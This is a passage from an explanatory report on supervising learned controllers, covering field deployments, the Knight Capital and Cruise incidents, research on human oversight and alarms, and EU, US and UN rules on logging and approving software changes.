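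510k Database, a third-party copy of FDA records, shows that the decision took 176 days. It lists no authorised predetermined change control plan, which would have let Insulet make certain later changes without another submission. *FDA clears Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm enhancements* (Law, 2025) reported that Insulet planned a US launch in the first half of 2026. The pump receives updates wirelessly and stores up to 90 days of the user's insulin history, so an investigator who arrives four months after an incident would need a copy from another source.

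The next version changed more and was tested on people. The Omnipod 6 algorithm, which FDA (2026) cleared in June, also adapts to how often and how much extra insulin the user requests, for example at meals. In a trial, 132 people used the old and new systems for four weeks each, in random order. The new one was no worse on the main measures of glucose control. No one had severe hypoglycaemia, even when participants then used the new system for another four to six weeks while requesting fewer extra doses.

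That adds up to 20 to 25 person-years on the new system. By the rule of three, having no cases of severe hypoglycaemia in that time cannot rule out a rate of 12 to 15 cases per 100 person-years. The trial is much better evidence about everyday glucose levels than about rare emergencies.

Because this software adapts to each person, a complete run record would need the adapted values as well as the version number.

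### A chemical plant in Japan

ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a distillation column. Yokogawa (2023), the industrial-automation company that supplies the controller, announced its official adoption after a field test of almost a year. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* describes an earlier test in which the controller ran the column for 35 days. In their announcement, the companies report that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control while the product met shipment standards. They also call this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

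The year-long test is a strength because a year includes many more changes in temperature, heat and the composition of the incoming material than 35 days. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* notes that these changes can affect product quality and energy use. But the main results cover quality, steam and running time. To judge the safeguards, an outside supervisor would also need the column's numerical limits, the number of times operators took over, the conditions for returning to manual control and a version history. The companies have not published a run record with this information.

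### Coal plants and warehouses

Four large coal-fired power plants in China have used DeepThermal, a learned controller for combustion. Su and colleagues report that its developers trained it on one to two years of operating data from more than 800 sensors, using the Lagrangian method. In live experiments at three levels of power output, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% within about an hour. Each experiment lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours, and the gains are relative to the starting values, so other changes in the plant could have contributed. Su and colleagues do not describe what the operators saw, how they could take back control or how the plants approved new versions.

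A more recent deployment is DeepStock, which decides how much stock to order for Alibaba's Tmall shopping site. Rawat summarises a 2026 paper on the system. By October 2025 it covered all of Tmall's products, more than 100,000 of them, in about twenty main warehouses. Its neural network outputs a target stock level, and the software then calculates the order:

order = max(target − stock on hand or on its way, 0).

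If the target is 500 units and the company has 420 in stock or on the way, the software orders 80. A planner can judge whether 500 is reasonable without studying the network, and can compare it with last month's sales, so it is helpful to log the target with each order.

Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so no version is trained on a full year's sales. Rawat notes that the paper leaves out implementation details for confidentiality, and his summary does not cover a fallback or a release test.

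### What field reports can show

Field reports show that a learned controller can run a particular process for a particular period. They are much weaker evidence about other controllers, sites or seasons, partly because developers choose where to try their systems and which results to publish.

DeepStock shows how much the choice of cases can affect a trial's result. In its first trial, on a hand-picked tenth of Tmall's international products, the system cut the time stock spent in the warehouse by 9.5 days. When it took over all international products, the reduction was 1 day. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the second figure comes from a different method, which compares the new policy with a simulation of the old one. Even so, a manager who had planned around the first result would have expected far too large a reduction.

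Short trials also miss important operating conditions. Luo and colleagues' tests fell mostly outside the hottest and coldest parts of the year. The savings were smaller in warm weather and when the building needed a lot of cooling, probably because the equipment was then close to its maximum capacity. A plant also has the least room to avoid a violation in those conditions. The engineers fixed software faults during the tests, so the average savings of 9% and 13% were not measured on a single version of the software.

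The developers or suppliers wrote most of the first-hand accounts, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. Their figures may still be right. Luo and colleagues discuss violations and failed models. They also compared their controller with a conventional one that engineers had tuned beforehand, which probably made the savings look smaller. But developers have little reason to publish a full account of a controller they abandoned. Insulet also ran its own trials, but the FDA could ask for more evidence and publish its doubts.

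Reviews can also assume that deployed controllers stay within limits, when they should check. Su and colleagues list deployments without separating ordinary from safe reinforcement learning, because they reason that any method in practical use must avoid violations. Luo and colleagues' results contradict this, since both the learned and the conventional controller sometimes broke limits.

Rawat counts a system as deployed only if its developers document what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how they measured its effects. This is a good test, but a supervisor should also ask for a dated list of versions, the number of interventions and of returns to conventional control, and the size and duration of each violation.

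### Multipliers in deployed systems

None of these accounts gives the value of a multiplier. Luo and colleagues had none to report, because their method did not penalize violations. DeepThermal's developers trained with multipliers, but Su and colleagues report only the gains in efficiency. The insulin documents describe glucose levels, doses and alerts.

The closest equivalent is a weight in DeepStock's reward. Alibaba values cutting the share of days a product is out of stock by one percentage point as much as cutting its time in the warehouse by about two days. Managers can understand and dispute this trade-off, but the company chose the weight in advance, so it is not a multiplier.

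The developers of MuZero-RC, another deployed system, tried multipliers and abandoned them. MuZero-RC decides how strongly to compress each frame of a video and must keep the video's data rate below a target. It has run on part of YouTube's traffic. Rawat reports that no single multiplier suited every video and target, and that the approach was hard to tune and performed poorly. The developers instead rewarded the controller for beating its own past results, first by exceeding the target less and then by improving picture quality.

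MuZero-RC's developers published how often the controller exceeded its target. In tests on 3,062 video clips, the conventional controller exceeded the target on 64% of clips and MuZero-RC on about 20%. The share of clips that exceeded it by more than 5% fell from about 6% to 2%. A supervisor can compare these figures with a limit, even though the developers had abandoned multipliers.

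## Incident investigations and studies of human supervisors

Records and diagnostics prevent harm only if people or software act on them. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital received warnings but did not treat them as warnings. The driverless-taxi company Cruise had a full recording of an accident, but its staff did not tell regulators the most important fact in it.

### Knight Capital's missing update

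Knight's trading software was automated but not learned. Its failure is still relevant because it began with one machine running the wrong version, which could happen to any learned controller that runs on several machines.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which followed an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the order. Knight wrote new code for a stock-exchange scheme due to start on 1 August 2012, and its technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

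The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the new orders started the old function on that server. Power Peg used to stop trading once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 engineers had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders.

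In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

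Knight's staff had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01 until the opening, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned a different set of orders, but the same missing code had caused the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

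After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so staff had to know them already. The screen also lagged during heavy trading and could not stop orders. If Knight's positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so even a perfect display would have given staff about one second before the account passed its limit.

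| When | Check | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving the share counter | The function no longer stopped when it had filled an order |
| 27 to 31 July 2012 | Have a second technician check each server, or compare its file hashes with the manifest | One server had the wrong code |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Send the error messages to someone who must respond | The same fault, up to 89 minutes before the market opened |
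| From 9:30 a.m. | Compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it | The server was still trading after it had filled the orders |
| From 9:30 a.m. | Block new orders once the account passes its limit | The growing positions, whatever their cause |

The SEC identified all of these gaps, although it did not mention hashes. Comparing hashes would have detected only the wrong files, but the automatic limit would have worked even if the new code had been faulty.

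Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too. This rollback restored a version that could not safely handle the orders then arriving, so anyone testing a rollback should use current inputs. Knight also had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

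### What Cruise recorded and what it disclosed

Cruise's cars used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to pull over. Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes.

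Exponent could reconstruct events to within hundredths of a second from the car's data. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software misclassified the crash as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side collision was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. The car finally stopped because the software treated a mismatch between one wheel's rotation and the others' as a malfunction.

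The software's classification of the event as a side collision would have misled an operator who saw nothing else. But one camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Live supervision still would probably not have helped much, because the second movement lasted only about 7 seconds.

The recordings reached Cruise's staff well before the company's first meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

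| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but no employee receives a notice |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues in a chat channel that the car moved after the impact, probably with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA and tries to play the video, but the connection fails and nobody mentions the dragging |
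| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report, which omits the dragging |

More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had learned of the dragging before the meetings that day. The plan for the meetings was to play the video without comment and then answer questions. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the written report. Two senior employees had to approve it, and nobody pointed out that it left out the dragging. The same paralegal filed the ten-day update, which reported nothing new, without a lawyer's review.

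On NHTSA's reporting form, companies describe in writing the events before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which took effect in September 2024, Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November 2023. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report every 90 days on significant software updates and on its safety measures and their thresholds, including any results that would require it to reduce operations. An internal reviewer would need much the same information to decide whether a new version should keep running.

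The sources disagree about intent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found no proof that employees had deliberately misled regulators. But the firm worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deal that lets it avoid prosecution if it meets the terms. The admission is stronger evidence than the company's own inquiry, although avoiding prosecution gave Cruise a good reason to accept the deal. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities commission also fined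 the company $112,500.

Whatever the intent, giving a regulator a video was a poor substitute for stating what had happened. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every accident report. The engineer who analysed the trace could also answer a direct question on a form about whether the vehicle moved after first contact. For a cooling plant, similar questions would be how long the violation lasted and whether the controller or its fallback was running the plant.

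Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Investigators studied Knight and Cruise because the harm was serious, and people rarely publish reports on missing updates that caused no trouble. Remedies are also easy to overrate in hindsight, since a second technician might have missed the eighth server too. Single incidents are better evidence that a safeguard can fail, and engineers can test for the specific faults they reveal.

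### Whether people can do the job

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably provide the protection these policies expect.

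One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less independently. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. If a faulty thermometer made a cooling plant's display show a healthy margin, an operator who ignored complaints from a hot office would make an omission error. An operator who raised the chilled-water setting on the display's advice, despite the complaints, would make a commission error.

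Field studies that Green cites found both too much trust and too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. US judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Making people more sceptical would therefore not solve the problem, because they also have to know when the system is wrong. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were one exception, and overrode many of their software's errors.

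Most of Green's recent examples involve decisions about individual people, where the right answer may never become known. Plant operators have an easier task in one respect, because they can check whether a measured temperature exceeds its limit and see the result of an intervention within minutes or hours. But Green also cites older research, which found that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to decline. If the controller fails on the hottest day, an operator may have to run the plant by hand after a year without practice.

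Expectations also affect how quickly people respond. Exponent's review for Cruise of driving research gives average response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard, and about 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night. Darkness may account for some of the difference. Operators of a controller that rarely fails would mostly face unexpected faults, and would usually need to diagnose the fault as well as notice it.

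Laboratory tasks can isolate such effects because the experimenter knows the right answer and can change one feature of a display at a time. But to measure missed faults in a one-hour session, the experimenter has to insert several, while a real plant may run for months without one. Participants also know that somebody is testing them. A display that helps in the laboratory is worth trying in a control room, but the laboratory error rate poorly predicts how many faults operators will miss there.

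### Alarms, authority and automatic fallback

Green's objection is strongest when a person has to judge every decision. Designers can ask less of the supervisor by making alarms fewer and better timed, giving somebody clear authority to stop the system, and having the system return to a safe state automatically.

False alarms add up quickly. Luo and colleagues' cooling plants had 24 limits on sensor readings. If software checks each limit every five minutes, it makes 6,912 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the operator gets about 69 a day, or one every 21 minutes. If a real problem occurs once a week, there are more than 480 false alarms for each real one, so an operator who ignores every alarm will be right about nearly all of them.

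Requiring two consecutive readings above the threshold would cut the false alarms to fewer than one a day if the errors are independent. A faulty thermometer would still trigger an alarm because its error persists. Waiting for the second reading also delays the alarm by five minutes, which the engineers must add to the lead time. Grouping alarms by fault helps as well. Knight's 97 emails came from a single fault, so one alarm sent to a named person, with a deadline for a response, would have been more useful.

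An alarm is of little use if nobody knows who may act on it. At Cruise, safety staff and engineers asked on the afternoon after the accident whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall record. California's motor-vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. This is a good argument for giving some authority to stop a system to people who do not stand to lose from stopping it, although they also need enough technical knowledge to avoid stopping a safe one.

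Automatic fallback is essential when harm grows as fast as it did at Knight. But Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out an automatic response meant to reduce risk. A fallback therefore needs its own tests, including cases in which the software has misdiagnosed the fault. For example, if a cooling plant's fallback closes a valve when a sensor reports a leak, engineers should also test what happens when the sensor is wrong.

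### A proposed right to override

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) combines these ideas in a proposal for buildings, power grids and traffic signals. Software would track four kinds of measure, and an override would become available when any of them crossed its threshold. The paper gives illustrative thresholds, but each city would set its own.

| Measure | Illustrative trigger |
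|---|---|
| Harm to a protected group compared with everyone else, each relative to a baseline such as demand | A ratio of 1.2 or more |
| Predicted rate of hazards | 1 in 10,000 hours or more |
| Loss of accessibility for a group | 30 minutes or more in 24 hours |
| Service quality | At or below a level set for each service |

Suppose a power shortage forces cuts. If customers with medical needs lose 6% of the electricity they require and other customers lose 5%, the ratio is 1.2 and the trigger applies. A supervisor can calculate this ratio from the log. The hazard trigger is much harder to verify because, by the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take nearly three and a half years without a hazard. The hazard trigger would therefore depend mostly on a model's predictions.

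The proposal has three levels of authority for overriding the controller. An engineer on duty may stop it for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk. A designated city official may pause it for up to 72 hours when it crosses a threshold for fairness, accessibility or service. A civic board that includes community representatives may suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic. Any resident may request an override, and every override produces a public notice, a log and a report.

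Each override switches to a fallback that engineers have tested. In an occupied building, the fallback keeps the temperature between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. Traffic signals return to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. For electricity, the fallback rotates power cuts among areas and caps the difference between groups. Mushkani proves that if the cap holds at every step, it also holds for the total over the period. The proof does not cover the time before the fallback starts.

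Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations. In the power simulation, the harm ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69 while total cuts stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours. The burden moved to general customers, whose losses rose from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours. On a simulated road network, median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, but average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds (about 12%).

The building simulation is the closest to a cooling plant. The controller lowered the heating in a community centre at 8 p.m., although older people were using it until 10. An override removed the two hours of discomfort and increased energy use by 77 kilowatt-hours, or about 1%. The staff had information that the controller lacked, which is probably when a human override is most useful.

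The simulations assume that the override happens when it should, so these results do not answer Green's objection. No human supervisor had to notice a problem, interpret a display or decide to act. All the data were synthetic, and the city staff and community groups that advised on the project did not endorse any of the thresholds. The proposal's algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measure crosses a threshold, but its draft policy requires an official or board to decide at the two higher levels. Before an emergency, a city would have to settle which rule applies.

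Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit it to public review. A plant's owner could gather such evidence through drills. Engineers could feed a false temperature rise to the operator's display, without changing the real plant, and record whether the operator noticed, what they did and how long they took. If operators caught the fault in all ten independent drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The owner would therefore need many more drills, some on night shifts and unannounced, before relying on an operator as the only safeguard.

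## Legal rules on logging and on approval of changes

Plant owners can adopt run records, admission tests and drills voluntarily, but many will do only what the law requires. The rules for AI systems, medical devices, banks, trading firms and vehicles differ widely. For each, a supervisor needs to know what the owner or maker must log, who may see the log, which changes need new approval, and what can be approved in advance.

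### Which controllers fall under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as ranking job applicants or acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety assessment. A learned insulin controller would usually be high-risk for this second reason.

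The duties on logging and oversight do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The main reasons it gives are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems that only optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested saves energy in ordinary buildings, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules might cover a controller for a district heating network, even one sold only as an energy saver, because a failure in winter could leave homes and hospitals without heat.

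The regulation moved industrial machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems already in service on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether retraining a system's weights counts as a change of design. If it does, a controller that retrains daily would lose the exemption almost immediately; otherwise, it could keep learning for years without coming under the new rules. The exemption also gives owners a reason to delay improvements.

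### What the AI Act requires in a log

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

The article sets a minimum list of log fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a controller in an electricity network, the article does not mention observations, actions, limits or software versions.

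Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, interpret the article as covering model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user overrides and adverse events. aai-institute's *Record keeping* adds unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour to the data behind it. These interpretations are sensible, since a log without the model version would be of little use for identifying a substantial modification. But a provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) could omit one of these fields and argue that the article does not name it.

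A technical standard could settle the list. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the draft stage by 2025. Under the Act, providers are presumed to comply if they follow either a European harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal or common specifications the Commission has adopted. An international standard does not by itself give them this presumption.

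Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months is short for a process that depends on the seasons. If a plant overheats in mid-July and an investigator arrives in February, an owner who kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the relevant one. An engineer comparing two summers would need more than a year of data.

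National authorities can obtain the logs from a provider through a reasoned request under Article 21. The European Union's 2026 amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain certain systems and preserve data about them. This power mainly concerns systems built on general-purpose AI models and those in very large online platforms, so it would rarely apply to a plant controller.

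Article 14 of the Act also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because the staff at Cruise who suggested a shutdown could not order one. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But these provisions do not require drills or other evidence that the overseers catch faults, which Green would demand before an agency adopts a system.

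### When a change needs a new EU assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

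Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

Suppose a heating network's controller retrains every night, and the first assessment describes the data it will use, the tests each version must pass and the limits that stay fixed. A version that passes those tests needs no new assessment. If the provider later adds a kind of sensor that the documentation does not mention, and the controller's accuracy falls below the required level, both conditions hold and the provider needs a new assessment.

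Many real changes are less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses invented cases about a system that ranks job applicants. In one, the employer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist on the supplier's settings page. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. In a third, the supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

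CERRE concludes that whether a change needs a new assessment depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. A provider could therefore avoid many later assessments by describing future changes in vague terms. Assessors can counter this by accepting a planned change only if the documentation also states the test it must pass.

Several systems can also become unsafe together when none has changed substantially on its own. In a hospital example from CERRE, one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward monitor from another supplier uses the score to set its alarm thresholds. An update covered by a plan approved in advance makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the monitor may now receive scores outside the range its maker tested, and its alarms may get worse. A cooling controller that relies on another company's weather forecasts could have the same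 problem.

For the Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The heating controller's provider would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment itself. An authority might see the evidence only after an accident, which makes the records especially important. Annex IV of the Act requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

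### Change plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, recommends that a plan have three parts. FDA staff had explained these parts that January in a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance (FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025). The last column of the table shows what an invented plan for a learned insulin controller might contain.

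| Part of the plan | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach | Retrain the weights twice a year on new glucose data, with the same inputs and maximum dose |
| Modification protocol | The methods for developing, testing and releasing each change | Run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 simulated days, and reject the new one if it causes more low blood sugar |
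| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the tests reduce the risks | Better dosing after meals, but possibly more low blood sugar at night, so half the tests cover nights |

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for later changes along with the device. Before releasing a change, the maker checks that the plan describes it, that staff followed the planned methods and that the new version met the performance criteria. If so, the maker documents the change in its own quality system and releases it without another submission. If the new version misses a criterion, even narrowly, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review.

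A plan belongs to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. If the maker significantly changes the device in a way the plan does not cover, the maker must make a new submission and establish the plan again. The plan governs changes to the device. Requirements for the device's own log come from other rules, such as the special controls for insulin controllers.

### An update to a diagnostic program

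Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version shows how a change under such a plan can work, although Fibresolve is not a controller. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, version 2 uses the version 1 method.

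In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. IMVARIA, which makes the system, took part in the study.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, out of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly cleared, out of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

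The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences were −1.2 to +9.1 points for detection and −0.5 to +3.7 points for clearing, so version 2 met the requirement by a wide margin.

The ten-point tolerance is more worrying than the result, because a new version whose true detection rate was several points lower could have passed. Ten percentage points is about eight of the 83 patients, or nearly a quarter of the 34 that version 1 found.

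The totals also imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two, because the two versions disagreed on 10 patients and version 2 was right about six more overall. The two new errors are 0.9% of the 222 cases that version 1 got right, so version 2 would have exceeded the 0.5% tolerance in Akhtyamov's admission test. Two cases out of 300 are too few to show that the update was harmful, but a reviewer should look at both before approving it.

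### Changes that nobody foresaw

The EU is considering similar plans for its medical-device law. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, support the idea but object that such plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies. They argue that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate changes this early, and that the plans leave no room for systems that adapt in open-ended ways. They add that US experience shows how much the plans' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

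The plans are optional. As the FDA explained in its webinar, makers can still submit any other change for review in the usual way. But this may be too slow for a device that needs frequent updates. The FDA took 176 days to decide on the Omnipod 5 change, and a controller that retrains every week would have produced 25 more versions in that time.

A stronger reply is that a maker can plan a procedure without predicting its result. Nobody knows what a controller's weights will be after next month's retraining, but the maker can decide now which data to use, which tests the new version must pass and which limits must stay the same. The objection still applies to new kinds of change, such as a different sensor or a new group of patients. A separate review is reasonable for these because nobody has yet designed the right tests.

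### Guidance for US banks

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice throughout a model's life. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, compare its outputs with real results and keep an inventory. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise and independence to judge it, and enough influence to get it changed.

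The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI.

It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", so whether it covers a learned trading or pricing policy depends partly on whether the policy produces such estimates. A network that estimates the value of an option clearly qualifies. A trading policy is harder to classify because its output is an order, such as "buy 500 shares", not an estimate. But many such policies choose their orders by estimating future profit or reward, and that part would fit the definition.

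It is also unclear which systems the guidance leaves out when it excludes agentic AI, because it does not define the term. It probably still covers an ordinary learned trading policy. The Federal Reserve describes agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, which suggests newer systems that plan and use tools, typically with a language model. A bank could argue that its trading policy is excluded, because the policy acts without waiting for a person and reinforcement-learning researchers routinely call such a policy an agent.

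The classification has limited effect, because the guidance is not enforceable and banks still need suitable controls for systems outside it. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulators also planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Binding rules for algorithmic trading in the EU

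Investment firms in the EU have stricter duties under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, whether their trading algorithms are hand-written or learned. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before deploying or substantially updating it. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. The firm must record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

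Before deployment, the firm must also set limits, including on the price, value and number of orders and on the size of positions. Automatic controls block orders that exceed certain limits, and staff must be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately (the regulation calls this "kill functionality"). Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Knight Capital's positions grew by about $12.5 million every five seconds, so the automatic blocks would have mattered more than the alerts.

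Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, high-frequency traders must keep detailed records of their orders for five years. National regulators may also require any algorithmic trading firm to describe its strategies and the limits on its systems.

Regulators do not approve each algorithm or update, so the firm itself makes the decision. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for a material change. A firm that retrains a policy every night could decide that each small update is immaterial, even if the policy behaves very differently after a month. It would be safer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one a person authorised. The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, under which an authority reviews the retraining procedure in advance.

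### Software versions and event records in vehicles

Two United Nations regulations, which apply in the EU and other countries, are more specific about versions. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its update process, valid for up to three years. The carmaker must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system. It must also keep data, which could be a hash, for checking that the software is intact.

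Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects a system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the carmaker may need an extension of the approval or a new one, and the software's identification number must then change. Inspectors can read the number through a standard connection in the car, or compare the installed versions with the carmaker's declaration. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, although Knight Capital's rollback showed that restoring the previous version is not always safe.

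UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. The car must record collisions, severe failures, and each time the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must include the date and time and make it possible to identify the software installed at that moment.

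This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a run record. An investigator can link an event to a version even if the car has been updated since. But the record consists of events, not continuous measurements, so it could show that an emergency manoeuvre began at 15:05:12 but not how the distance to the car ahead had changed over the previous minute. National law determines who may read the data.

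### Whether the law should name the numbers

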